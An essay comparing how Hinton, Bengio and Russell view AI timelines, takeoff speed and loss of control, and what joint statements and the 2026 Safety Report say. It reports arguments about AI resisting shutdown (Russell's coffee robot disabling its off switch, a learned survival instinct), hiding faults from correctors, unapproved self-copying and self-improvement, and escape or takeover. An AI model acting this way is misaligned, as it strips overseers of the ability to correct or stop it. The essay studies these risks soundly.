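In the same interview, Hinton described using an AI model to test an idea for an algorithm he'd had 30 years earlier. The model designed the experiment, ran the code and gave him the results within minutes. The same work would once have taken about a week. Hinton still chose the problem and decided what the results meant.

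His example shows why research might speed up, but by less than people expect. Suppose an experiment takes seven days to run and one day to think about. If the seven days shrink to a few minutes, the researcher finishes about eight times as fast. Even an infinitely fast assistant could not improve on that while a person still had to spend the day thinking. The speedup becomes much larger only when AI can also choose the problems and interpret the results.

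The word "gradual" fits Hinton poorly. Up to 2025 he predicted when AI would overtake people but said little about what would follow, so his statements don't amount to a prediction of a slow takeoff. Since the autumn of 2026 he has treated a rapid explosion as a real possibility, but he has not said in his own name how long he thinks it would take.

When he explains what frightens him, he talks about the difference in intelligence. In Toronto he compared a person supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and said that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He also stressed that being intelligent is different from wanting what people want. These points would hold even if AI took fifty years to surpass people, though the speed affects how long people have to find a solution.

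### Bengio's argument in 2023

Bengio has written far more than Hinton about his reasons, which makes it easier to see what they depend on. In May 2023 he published an essay, Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, that sets out definitions, hypotheses and claims almost like a proof. He calls an AI "potentially rogue" if it acts autonomously and could behave in ways that are catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. His argument runs as follows, with the last step added from the June FAQ:

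1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle be as intelligent as a person.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would become more intelligent than people, because its copies can pool what they learn and because it can read so much more.
3. Researchers already know how to train AI to pursue goals, by rewarding it when it succeeds.
4. Once researchers know the principles behind human-level learning, somebody could therefore build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals on its own.
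5. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals reliably protected human well-being, and nobody knows how to make sure that they do.
6. Somebody may well build one. A few people might do it deliberately because they want to kill others. Companies and armies might do it by accident, because AI that acts more independently is more useful to them.
7. AI could be dangerous even without surpassing people at everything. If it were very good with language, for instance, it could manipulate people or pay them to do things for it.

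Bengio's argument includes no date or takeoff speed. Yudkowsky needed self-improvement to explain how AI would get from human level to far beyond it, while Bengio's second step explains this by the ordinary advantages of computers. All seven steps would still hold if an intelligence explosion were impossible. They would also hold if human-level AI were a century away, though there would be less reason to hurry.

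The second step is easier to dispute than it looks. Bengio acknowledges that the brain has evolved ways of learning that AI lacks. He replies that the brain had to run on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips can use about a million, so engineers may be able to use designs that could not have evolved. However, the step starts with a computer that already learns as well as a person. Building one may be the hardest part, and the advantages of computers don't explain how researchers would do it.

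The fifth step has a different weakness, because researchers might learn to align AI before anybody builds a superintelligent one. Bengio answers that they haven't done so yet, and that a small mismatch between what people want and what an AI pursues could grow into a large one when the AI is much more powerful than people are. He compares this to corporations. Society wants them to provide useful things but tells them to maximise profit within the law, and the biggest ones are best at finding loopholes or getting the law changed.

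### Where speed enters his estimate of the risk

In the FAQ Bengio invited experts to work out the risk for themselves, using their own estimates of four probabilities. All four assume that governments don't introduce important new rules:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a medium-sized company can afford.
- B: if so, somebody will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
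- C: if so, somebody will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even then, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then:

risk = A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. With invented figures of 50 per cent for A, 30 for B, 40 for C and 80 for D, the middle part is 58 per cent and the risk is about 6 per cent.

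Bengio's formula has no separate term for takeoff speed. But speed could affect D, because defences are more likely to fail if AI improves faster than people can adapt. If a sudden jump cut D from 80 to 40 per cent, the risk would triple to about 17 per cent. A longer timeline would lower A instead. If A were 10 per cent, the risk would fall to about 1 per cent, though much of the risk removed would be postponed to later decades, when more people might have had time to prepare.

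### Bengio's dates

Bengio's timeline shortened about as sharply as Hinton's. In the FAQ he gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence, after once thinking it would take 20 to 100. In his Senate testimony he said that human-level AI could arrive in a few years to a couple of decades, and that he had previously expected it to take a few decades to a century.

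These figures are nearly the same for two different levels of ability. Taken literally, they suggest a short takeoff, as one would expect from the second step of his argument. But he may not have been distinguishing between the two levels at the time, so the figures are weak evidence of how long he expected a takeoff to last.

Bengio also told the senators that Hinton and LeCun, who had won the same prize as him for the same work, now shared his shorter timeline. By his account, Hinton thought researchers probably already had all the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning. The shorter timeline was clearly not enough to make LeCun as alarmed as the other two. Bengio wrote a year later that he had often debated AI risk with LeCun, whose views on some of the questions are very different from his.

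The date matters to Bengio mainly because governments are slow. He told the Senate that arrival within five years would be "particularly worrisome", since scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need much longer to deal with the risks. In the FAQ he wrote that people would be lucky if superhuman AI took many more decades, as he hoped it would, because they would have more time to prepare and adapt. He argued that nobody could rule out its arriving soon, without claiming to know that it would.

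### The sudden jump that Bengio feared most

Bengio also writes in the FAQ that he is most concerned about a sudden advance, in which somebody discovers a better algorithm, runs it with the enormous amounts of data and computing power that already exist, and gets "a major jump in intelligence". The new system might be far above human level, or far above every other AI, and the people in charge of it would be holding something like dynamite.

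This is a sudden jump in the level of capability, as early rationalist writers feared, but it has a different cause. Yudkowsky's scenario has an AI finding the improvements and rewriting itself, whereas in Bengio's a person finds one improvement, and the jump is large because companies have already built the computers needed to exploit it.

Christiano's argument for continuous progress counts against this scenario, which depends on an improvement that does little until somebody gets it completely right. Such an improvement is possible, but Bengio doesn't say how likely he thinks it is.

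He also wrote more generally that he was concerned about how fast AI's intelligence could grow. People and institutions would have a chance to adapt if it grew slowly enough, but the danger would increase greatly if it grew too quickly. He noted that superhuman AI would be the first technology able to create smarter versions of itself. He told the Senate that people "may only have a few chances" to align superhuman AI, because they tend to close a loophole only after somebody has exploited it. Yudkowsky and Soares later said that people have only one chance to align it.

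In 2023 Bengio already held much of the early rationalist view. He feared a sudden jump, thought AI might improve itself, and doubted that people could learn safely by trial and error. The seven steps above include none of this, and give reasons to worry about superhuman AI however it arrives. He thought a sudden jump would be the worst way for it to arrive, but gave no estimate of how long a takeoff would last.

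### From human level to superintelligence in months

Bengio came closest to giving one in July 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He answers people who see no need to worry, including those who expect AI to reach human level and then stop. "Human level" here means as good as a human expert at nearly every mental task.

Bengio replies that AI only has to match the best people at AI research, not people at everything, before it can go further. Once such a system exists, its owner can run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break, just as one model already serves millions of users. A company with 2,000 researchers that ran 200,000 copies would have about a hundred times as many researchers as before. They could design better AI, which would do still better research. Bengio writes that AI might then go from human level to superintelligence "in a matter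 of months", possibly all inside one company.

This passage describes recursive self-improvement much as Good did, and it is a claim about takeoff speed. A takeoff lasting months would fall near the fast end of Bostrom's "moderate" category. The passage conflicts with descriptions of Bengio as expecting gradual growth.

In defence of that description, Bengio wrote that it would "possibly" take months, so he was not predicting it. Also, a hundred times as many researchers would not make progress a hundred times as fast if they all had to wait for the same computers, a problem he doesn't discuss in the post. Still, he chose the example, and he used it to show that superintelligence was plausible.

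Bengio is much less definite about timelines in the post. He wrote that progress might continue at the same rate or might stall, in which case human-level AI could take decades. He thought the only reasonable response was to plan for both. Since laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place, people would have to start before they knew whether progress would stall. He was open to a timeline of anywhere from a few years to several decades, followed by a takeoff of months.

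He also gave reasons for concern that don't involve a takeoff. One company or government might use human-level AI to dominate everybody else. He wrote that many other serious harms could happen on the way to human level, and that researchers need to work out how to make AI safe before it gets there, "whatever its timeline".

### Bengio since 2025

In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio recalled that ChatGPT had made him realise AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He argued against building agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Instead, he proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would help people understand things and monitor other AI systems. He and several colleagues made the same proposal that year in the paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

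Bengio thinks speed makes the problem worse, but he proposes to solve it by changing what people build, which suggests that his concern depends more on whether AI has goals than on how fast it advances. He had already written in 2023 that he was quite confident people could build a superhuman AI that only answered questions and was both useful and safe. He worried mainly that somebody could easily turn it into an agent. So a superhuman system without goals would worry him much less than one with goals, even if it appeared overnight, and an agent would still be dangerous even if people had watched it improve for twenty years.

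Journalists have often wanted a date from Bengio. The headline of an October 2025 article, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), put the danger "within 10 years". That timeline, which does not address takeoff speed, falls within the range of 2028 to 2043 that he gave in 2023.

In a September 2026 essay for Time, *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI. Such incidents can happen without superintelligence or a takeoff of any kind, so they support his claim that AI can be dangerous before it surpasses people at everything. They are weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do, or about whether people would get a similar warning before one caused a catastrophe.

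Later that month, Bengio and Hinton signed a paper that Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported as a warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. The subject was largely new for Hinton, but Bengio had been making the same basic argument since at least July 2024. The paper is therefore better evidence of a change in Hinton's public position than in Bengio's.

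In November Bengio said that people are "racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News, *We're racing towards huge dangers*). In 2024 he had written that companies and countries were racing to build human-level AI without knowing how to control it. If that is the problem, a longer timeline or a slower takeoff would not help unless people used the extra time to make AI safe.

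## Stuart Russell: concern without a short timeline

Stuart Russell began warning the public about AI at least eight years before ChatGPT changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds. In 2014 he wrote an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It was presented as a review of *Transcendence*, a film in which a superintelligent machine threatens to take over the world, but he told the writer Martin Ford in *Stuart J. Russell* (2018) that its real point was that people could lose control of their future to machines. His concern did not depend on a short timeline. When his main book on the subject, *Human Compatible*, came out in 2019, he thought superintelligence might be 80 years away.

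### A machine with the wrong objective

Nearly all AI research, Russell argues, follows a "standard model" in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how best to achieve it. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from the book, explains why this becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable:

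1. People can't describe everything they care about completely and correctly, so the objective leaves something out.
2. The machine pursues the objective it has, even at the expense of whatever is missing from it.
3. Whatever the objective is, the machine is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and controls more resources.
4. A sufficiently capable machine will therefore expect people to try to switch it off, and will act first to prevent them.

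A robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee can't do so if somebody switches it off. If it is clever enough, it will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death.

Russell's argument matters only if the machine is very capable, but its steps are the same whether the machine became capable in a week or over a century. The argument doesn't depend on Good's loop of self-improvement either. In Yudkowsky's older story, an AI's values could change as it rewrote itself, whereas Russell's machine does harm by pursuing exactly the objective people gave it.

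The argument fits a chess program better than a chatbot, which learns much of its behaviour by imitating human writing and may not pursue any objective so single-mindedly. Russell has since described another way such a system might come to resist people. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he told a conference in New Delhi that a survival instinct learned from humans would give AI a reason to act against people first if it faced a threat. This explanation doesn't depend on how fast AI advances either.

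His remedy is to build machines that try to achieve what people want without being certain what that is. Russell (2022) explains in *If We Succeed* that such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing her 10. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, her expected gain is 2 points. If it leaves the switch alone, and she knows whether the plan is good, she will stop a bad plan and allow a good one, so her expected gain is 6.

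The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain. If it is 99 per cent sure that its plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 points. Leaving the choice to an owner who wrongly stops one good plan in twenty is worth only about 9.4, so the robot would do better to ignore her. The remedy works only if the machine stays uncertain enough, or if it understands how and when people make mistakes.

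Russell wants researchers to rebuild each branch of AI, from planning to game playing, without assuming the machine already knows the objective. He expects this to be an enormous job, which is the main reason time matters to him.

### How his timeline has changed

The first edition of Russell's textbook, which he dates to 1994, ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?" He told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that at the time he thought dangerous AI was very far off and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks once they could see them. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. Nobody knew how to build human-level AI, but he could see that a way might emerge. So a change in his timeline helped make him concerned, though the change was only from very far off to possibly in view.

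At a meeting of the World Economic Forum, Russell guessed, strictly off the record, that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. According to Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a newspaper article about his guess appeared less than two hours later. He has been reluctant to name a date ever since.

He gave Ford the same estimate for human-level AI in 2018, but only "when pressed". He compared such forecasts to one by the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said in a speech in September 1933 that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that AI also needed conceptual breakthroughs, whose timing nobody can predict, and that these had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines. AI companies have since made a great deal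 of progress using both, which is a reason to be cautious about his longer estimates.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell gave a timeline of about 80 years and noted that it was considerably more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. By 2022 he was instead quoting a range from John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who said in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". Russell wrote that this was still true.

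Russell sounded more worried in December 2025 than he had four years earlier, when he likened his concern to how he felt about climate change and said it was not a "visceral fear". In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he told Whitworth that the danger now felt "quite a lot closer". Yet in the same interview he doubted that chatbots would lead to human-level AI, and thought they might have more or less reached a plateau because companies had used up the best text. Models kept improving quickly in 2026, but the interview is still unusually good evidence about what his concern depends on, because he was more worried even though he thought the leading technology might be stalling.

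A month later he told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was a 25 per cent chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come before the AI investment bubble bursts. He put the chance of the bubble bursting first at 75 per cent, and hoped its collapse would bring a decade of respite. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a February podcast, he still considered human-level AI several major breakthroughs away.

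His shortest forecast concerns a different danger, the misuse of open-weight models, which anybody can download and alter. In November 2026 he warned that within a year these models might pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people (Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026)). He meant that people could remove the safeguards and use the models to make biological weapons, which they could do with AI well below human level.

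A 25 per cent chance of human-level AI within a few years would alarm most people, but Russell's standard for acceptable risk is so strict that even a tiny chance would concern him. He told Whitworth that an acceptable probability of human extinction would be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. If human-level AI had only a one in a thousand chance of arriving soon, and then a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, the overall risk would be one in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the upper end of that range. The timeline would matter much more to somebody who would accept more risk in return for AI's benefits.

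### Why he would start decades early

When researchers should start work on a danger depends on both when it will arrive and how long the solution will take. If superintelligence is 80 years away and making it safe will take 60, they have to begin within 20 years. They can wait 70 years if making it safe will take only ten.

Russell thinks nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he writes, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because they couldn't say in advance how long the work would take. He has also imagined a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sending back an out-of-office reply.

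The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

Robin Hanson, who in 2008 had argued against a local intelligence explosion, was not persuaded. In his review of the book, *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), he points out that engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to stop it failing, and he sees no reason why AI should be different. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody knows how AI systems in the distant future will be organised. They might be many small services, none of which acts on the whole world. Hanson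 compares Russell's warning to one about nuclear weapons in 1500, when the best response would have been to save resources and wait.

This is a strong objection if AI advances slowly, and Russell himself held much the same view in 1994. He now answers that developers already give machines fixed objectives, so researchers can study what goes wrong with this design without knowing what a superintelligent system will look like. His example is social media, where he says algorithms designed to maximise clicks have learned to manipulate what users want. That would suggest people don't always fix a bad objective, even when its effects appear gradually and in public. But the evidence is disputed. The blogger Scott Alexander's otherwise admiring *Book Review* (2020) cites studies in which YouTube's algorithms did not tend to radicalise viewers.

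Russell has also described an example that supports Hanson. He told Ford that if a domestic robot cooked the family cat because it didn't understand the cat's sentimental value, nobody would buy such a robot again. Companies therefore have to solve some version of the problem to sell their robots. But that failure is obvious, and a machine that can predict people will correct it has a reason to hide its faults. Gradual progress would give engineers plenty of practice with obvious failures, but perhaps much less with hidden ones.

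He made a related point to Whitworth, comparing advanced AI to an aeroplane that carries the whole world, never lands, and has to work perfectly from its first flight, without a test. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people get only one try, and gradual progress would weaken it in the same way. But Russell is less pessimistic than they are, and said in the same interview that he thought a safe superintelligent system was possible. The headline of an October 2026 article in The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, attributes a bleaker view to him. If alignment were impossible, the later arrival of advanced AI would only delay the danger.

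### Whether Russell is a gradualist

In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats Good's intelligence explosion as possible. If it happens before people have learned to control machines only slightly more intelligent than themselves, he writes, "we would have no time left to solve the control problem". He is describing a hard takeoff, since a takeoff of several years would leave some time. In an explosion, people would need a solution sooner, before the first superhuman machine existed. But a wrong objective is dangerous with or without an explosion, and Alexander notes that Russell doesn't assume a very fast takeoff.

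Russell's long timeline doesn't rule out a sudden arrival. He writes in the book that superintelligence could come quite suddenly if it needed only one more conceptual breakthrough, and that people have some breathing space because it needs several. By his reasoning, once researchers have made all but one of those breakthroughs, superintelligence could come suddenly, even if it took them 79 years to reach that point.

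He described one such jump to Ford, saying that once a general AI gets past a kindergartner's reading level, "it will shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done". A machine that can read at all can read every book ever written, so it would soon know far more than any person. As with Hinton's copies that share what they learn, this jump doesn't require the machine to redesign itself.

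Taken alone, the remark is a prediction that AI's abilities will jump suddenly. Later in the same interview, however, Russell said that human-level AI would not be "a single finishing line". He expected machines to overtake people at one kind of task after another, and said that an early general AI would still be unable to learn everything about the world by itself, or to control the world. People would have to supply much of its knowledge. These statements are hard to reconcile with the earlier remark unless he meant that only the machine's knowledge would jump suddenly, and not all of its abilities.

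Language models have since partly tested this prediction. They can answer questions about texts far too hard for a child in kindergarten, and on more subjects than any person could, but their other abilities took years to improve. Russell could reply that they didn't really understand what they read. He wrote in 2022 that language systems processed thousands of times more text than any human had ever read, yet their understanding was brittle and "often parrot-like". If so, the prediction could still be correct, but it would be hard to tell when a machine has crossed the threshold.

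In the same 2022 article, he wrote that there would be "no single moment" at which AI exceeds human intelligence, because its abilities are so uneven. A chess program plans very well but has no memory, while a search engine can't plan but stores and recalls information very well. He expects that by the time AI matches people at everything, it will already be far ahead of them at many things. Takeoff might therefore look very short if it is measured from when AI catches up with humans at its weakest skill, even if every skill had improved steadily for decades. Russell can fairly be called a gradualist about how AI will approach human level, but that is a poor guide to how long he thinks progress beyond that level would take.

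He has said little about that since. He did not co-write the September 2026 paper on automated AI research that Hinton and Bengio signed, so its account of an explosion is not evidence of what he expects. He came closest to the subject in May 2026, as an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. SecurityWeek reported that he told the court the first company to develop human-level AI would have a very big advantage and an increasingly big lead over everyone else. Early rationalists also expected the leader to pull away from its rivals, because its AI would improve itself. But a company's lead could also grow because it earned more money and attracted more customers, which might take years.

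## What the joint statements and reports say about speed

Hinton, Bengio and Russell have also signed or co-written documents with many other people. Campaigners and journalists often cite these documents as evidence that scientists as a group are worried about AI. Seven of the best known, published between 2017 and 2026, contain much less about speed than the three men have said on their own.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit headed by Max Tegmark, organised three of the seven. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference in California and lists 23 rules for developing AI. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for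 it and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. The institute launched that statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is the shortest of the seven. Its single sentence calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

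In October of that year, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) set out the dangers at more length. Russell was among its 24 authors, and *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024) comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao signed it after a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 (Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises for governments the research on AI's abilities and risks.

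| Document | Timeline | Takeoff speed | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | None | None | Needs strict controls, because it could be rapid |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No date, but AI is already "becoming human-competitive" | None | Not mentioned |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Science paper, May 2024 | AI might outperform people in many critical areas this decade or next | No length, but progress might be explosive | AI already helps to speed up AI research |
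| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Catastrophe is possible "within our lifetimes" | None | Forbidden without human approval and assistance |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None, but the preamble mentions companies' goal of building it in the coming decade | None | Not mentioned |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Human-level AI by 2030 is one of four plausible scenarios | No agreed view, but decades of progress might happen in years | Might speed up progress, but there is little evidence |

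None of the seven statements and reports contains an estimate of how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it. Where the signatories or authors mention time, they mostly mean the time until AI reaches some dangerous level of ability.

### Dates that almost anyone could accept

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people "must take seriously the possibility" of AI outperforming humans in many critical areas within that decade or the next. The next decade ends in about 2039, so the period roughly matches the 5 to 20 years that Hinton and Bengio each gave at the time. But the sentence doesn't include a probability, so an author who put the chance at 10 per cent could accept it, and so could one who put it at 90. The authors also wrote that they didn't know how long it would take to develop the important abilities AI still lacked.

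A later statement in the Beijing series, from the group's 2024 meeting in Venice, includes the disagreement. According to the statement, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, experts agree that AI matching or surpassing human intelligence is likely "in the coming decades", and many of them think it will arrive imminently. The text does not show which of the signatories hold that second view.

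The 2025 statement on superintelligence contains no dates, but the preamble and press release that accompanied it do. According to the preamble, AI companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade. The institute's press release, by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, goes further and reports that leading experts believe it is less than ten years away. It also quotes Bengio as saying that AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks "within just a few years", which is a much lower bar than superintelligence. Russell's comment in the press release contains no date. He calls the proposal a requirement for adequate safety measures, and bases it on developers' own warnings that the technology could cause extinction.

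More than 71,000 people have signed the statement's call for a ban, but signing it doesn't imply agreement with the forecasts that accompany it. Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence until 2100 could sign without contradicting themselves.

Groups of scientists can agree on a precise date if the danger is close and specific. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the latest statement in the Beijing series, which Bengio, Russell and Yao signed. The signatories warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would have access to some kinds of cyberattack that only states can carry out now. The university's summary describes loss of control as a later challenge and gives no date for it.

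### Why a ban on self-improvement is not a forecast

Good's loop appears most clearly in the Asilomar principles, the oldest of the seven documents. The 22nd principle requires strict safety and control measures for AI designed to improve or copy itself in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". It contains no claim that such a system will exist and no definition of "rapidly". The 19th principle is even more cautious, advising against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's capabilities because there was no consensus on them.

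The Beijing statement goes further than requiring controls and proposes five red lines, which are limits no AI should cross. Four concern seeking power, helping develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving the people who design or regulate AI. The other is that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS says this includes building new AI systems at least as capable as the original.

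The red line shows that the signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, thought unsupervised self-improvement was possible and dangerous enough to need a rule. It isn't evidence that they expected an intelligence explosion, because people often make rules to prevent events they think are unlikely. A petrol station bans smoking because a fire would be so destructive, even though the owner doesn't expect one on any given day.

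The rule also concerns supervision, not speed. Suppose a company's AI designs a better version of itself every day, and engineers help with each new version and approve it. The company could arguably reach superintelligence in a month without crossing the red line. But a program that can copy itself onto other people's computers without permission would cross the line even if it never became more intelligent.

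The rule makes sense even if takeoff is slow. Safety tests apply only to the system that people tested, so an AI that changes itself without permission may no longer be safe, whether the change took an hour or a year. Unapproved copies are also harder to find and switch off.

The statement's signatories wanted researchers to develop ways of testing for the red lines before there was a meaningful risk of AI crossing them. They therefore seem to have thought in March 2024 that some time remained, but they did not estimate how much.

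### What the Science paper adds about pace

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues described a mild form of recursive self-improvement that was already happening in 2023. Progress in AI "also enables faster progress", they wrote, because developers increasingly used AI assistants to write code and collect data for the next systems. They saw no fundamental reason for progress to slow or stop at human level, partly because of the advantages of computers that Hinton and Bengio had already described. They also noted that technology companies had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger.

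The Science version also says that AI might "progress explosively" and that there might be "sudden AI breakthroughs". The first phrase suggests a jump in the rate of progress, and the second a jump in capability. But the paper gives no probability or length of time for either, so an author who thought an explosion was a remote possibility could have accepted both phrases.

To deal with their differences, the authors proposed policies that should work despite "disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines". One is for AI companies to make if-then commitments, promising particular safety measures if they find particular dangerous abilities. For example, a company might promise to lock down any model that could break into a bank's computers. The promise would take effect whenever such a model appeared, whether in 2026 or 2046, so people with very different timelines could support it.

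However, such promises depend more on takeoff speed than on timelines. They work only if developers test often enough to notice a dangerous ability before it does harm. If a company tests its AI every three months and the takeoff lasts two weeks, the AI could pass every threshold between tests. The authors mainly proposed preparing for the largest risks well before they appear. They pointed out that the world had taken decades to confront climate change, and warned that decades could be too long for AI.

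### Four scenarios in the 2026 report

The Safety Report is the most detailed of the seven on speed, and the least committed to a single view. More than 100 experts contributed, with Bengio as chair and Hinton and Russell among the senior advisers. The writing group was very unlikely to agree on one forecast, because it included both Tom Davidson, in whose model AI takes over all human jobs within a few years, and Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI will transform society over decades, as earlier technologies did.

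Instead, the report sets out four scenarios for 2030, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, developed with the report's team:

- **Progress stalls.** AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off in a similar way after about 1960.
- **Progress slows.** AI becomes a useful assistant but still can't learn new skills well. The historical comparison is the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed once researchers had found the easy ones.
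- **Progress continues.** AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month. Computer chips improved at a similarly steady exponential rate for five decades.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at mental work, partly because AI coding assistants contribute more and more to AI research. The comparison is DNA sequencing, which improved at an ever faster rate between 2000 and 2020 as scientists invented new methods.

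The writers call all four scenarios plausible and report "little expert consensus" about which is most likely. In the fastest, AI reaches roughly human level in 2030, and the scenario ends there, where a takeoff would begin. The scenarios therefore cover a wide range of timelines but contain almost nothing about takeoff speed.

In the report's discussion of the automation of AI research, Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters gave the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in forecasting AI gave a median of 20 per cent, and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting all kinds of events, gave 8 per cent. The figure rose to 18 per cent on the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. This was presumably the superforecasters' figure, since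 the experts' was already higher.

Six years of progress in two would be triple the earlier pace. That is a large increase, but it's only the low end of MacAskill's estimate of three to five years of progress in one, and far slower than a takeoff lasting days. Most of the forecasters thought even a tripling was unlikely.

The evidence for a bigger acceleration was mixed at the end of 2025, when the report's coverage stops. In one set of tests, AI did better than people on two-hour AI engineering tasks but worse on eight-hour ones. Real research also involves vague goals, and it can take a long time to find out whether a new method has worked. The writers still warn that if each advance that speeds up research also makes the next one easier, "decades of progress could happen in years", though they admit that researchers have very little evidence about such feedback loops.

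The report discusses sudden jumps separately. Language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, while their overall performance improved steadily. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. A jump in hacking skill alone can be dangerous, but early rationalist writers feared a jump in general ability.

The report's discussion of loss of control relies on none of this. It covers whether AI would have the abilities needed to escape human control, whether it would tend to use them against people's wishes, and whether people had deployed it where it could do serious damage. Automating AI research matters because it could cause these three conditions to be met sooner, but they could also be met after decades of slow progress.

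According to a disclaimer at the front, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio or any other contributor. Readers therefore can't treat its four scenarios as Bengio's own forecast, and there is even less reason to attribute them to Hinton and Russell, who were only advisers. In an opinion article quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the report's authors wrote that the field was advancing "far too fast" for one annual report to keep up. But that describes current progress, and it would be true in several of the scenarios.

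### What a signature can show

A signature shows that someone was willing to support a text in public, but not why they supported it or what else they believe, including their timeline for AI. Hinton and Russell both signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Hinton had just shortened his timeline sharply, while a year earlier Russell had still endorsed McCarthy's range of five to 500 years.

An equally mixed group signed the pause letter, including Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks people will get only one chance to align a superintelligence. The organisers acknowledged in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not all the signatories agreed with them completely, and said they didn't think full consensus on the difficult issues was possible.

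The organisers may have left out claims about speed because they could not have got such wide agreement otherwise, so the omission does not show that the signatories think speed is unimportant. TechYes, a technology news site, reports that the extinction statement was kept to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories. Agreement was already difficult at Asilomar six years earlier. Patrick Lin, who attended the conference, describes it in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* as an attempt to set standards in a field with "no cohesive identity".

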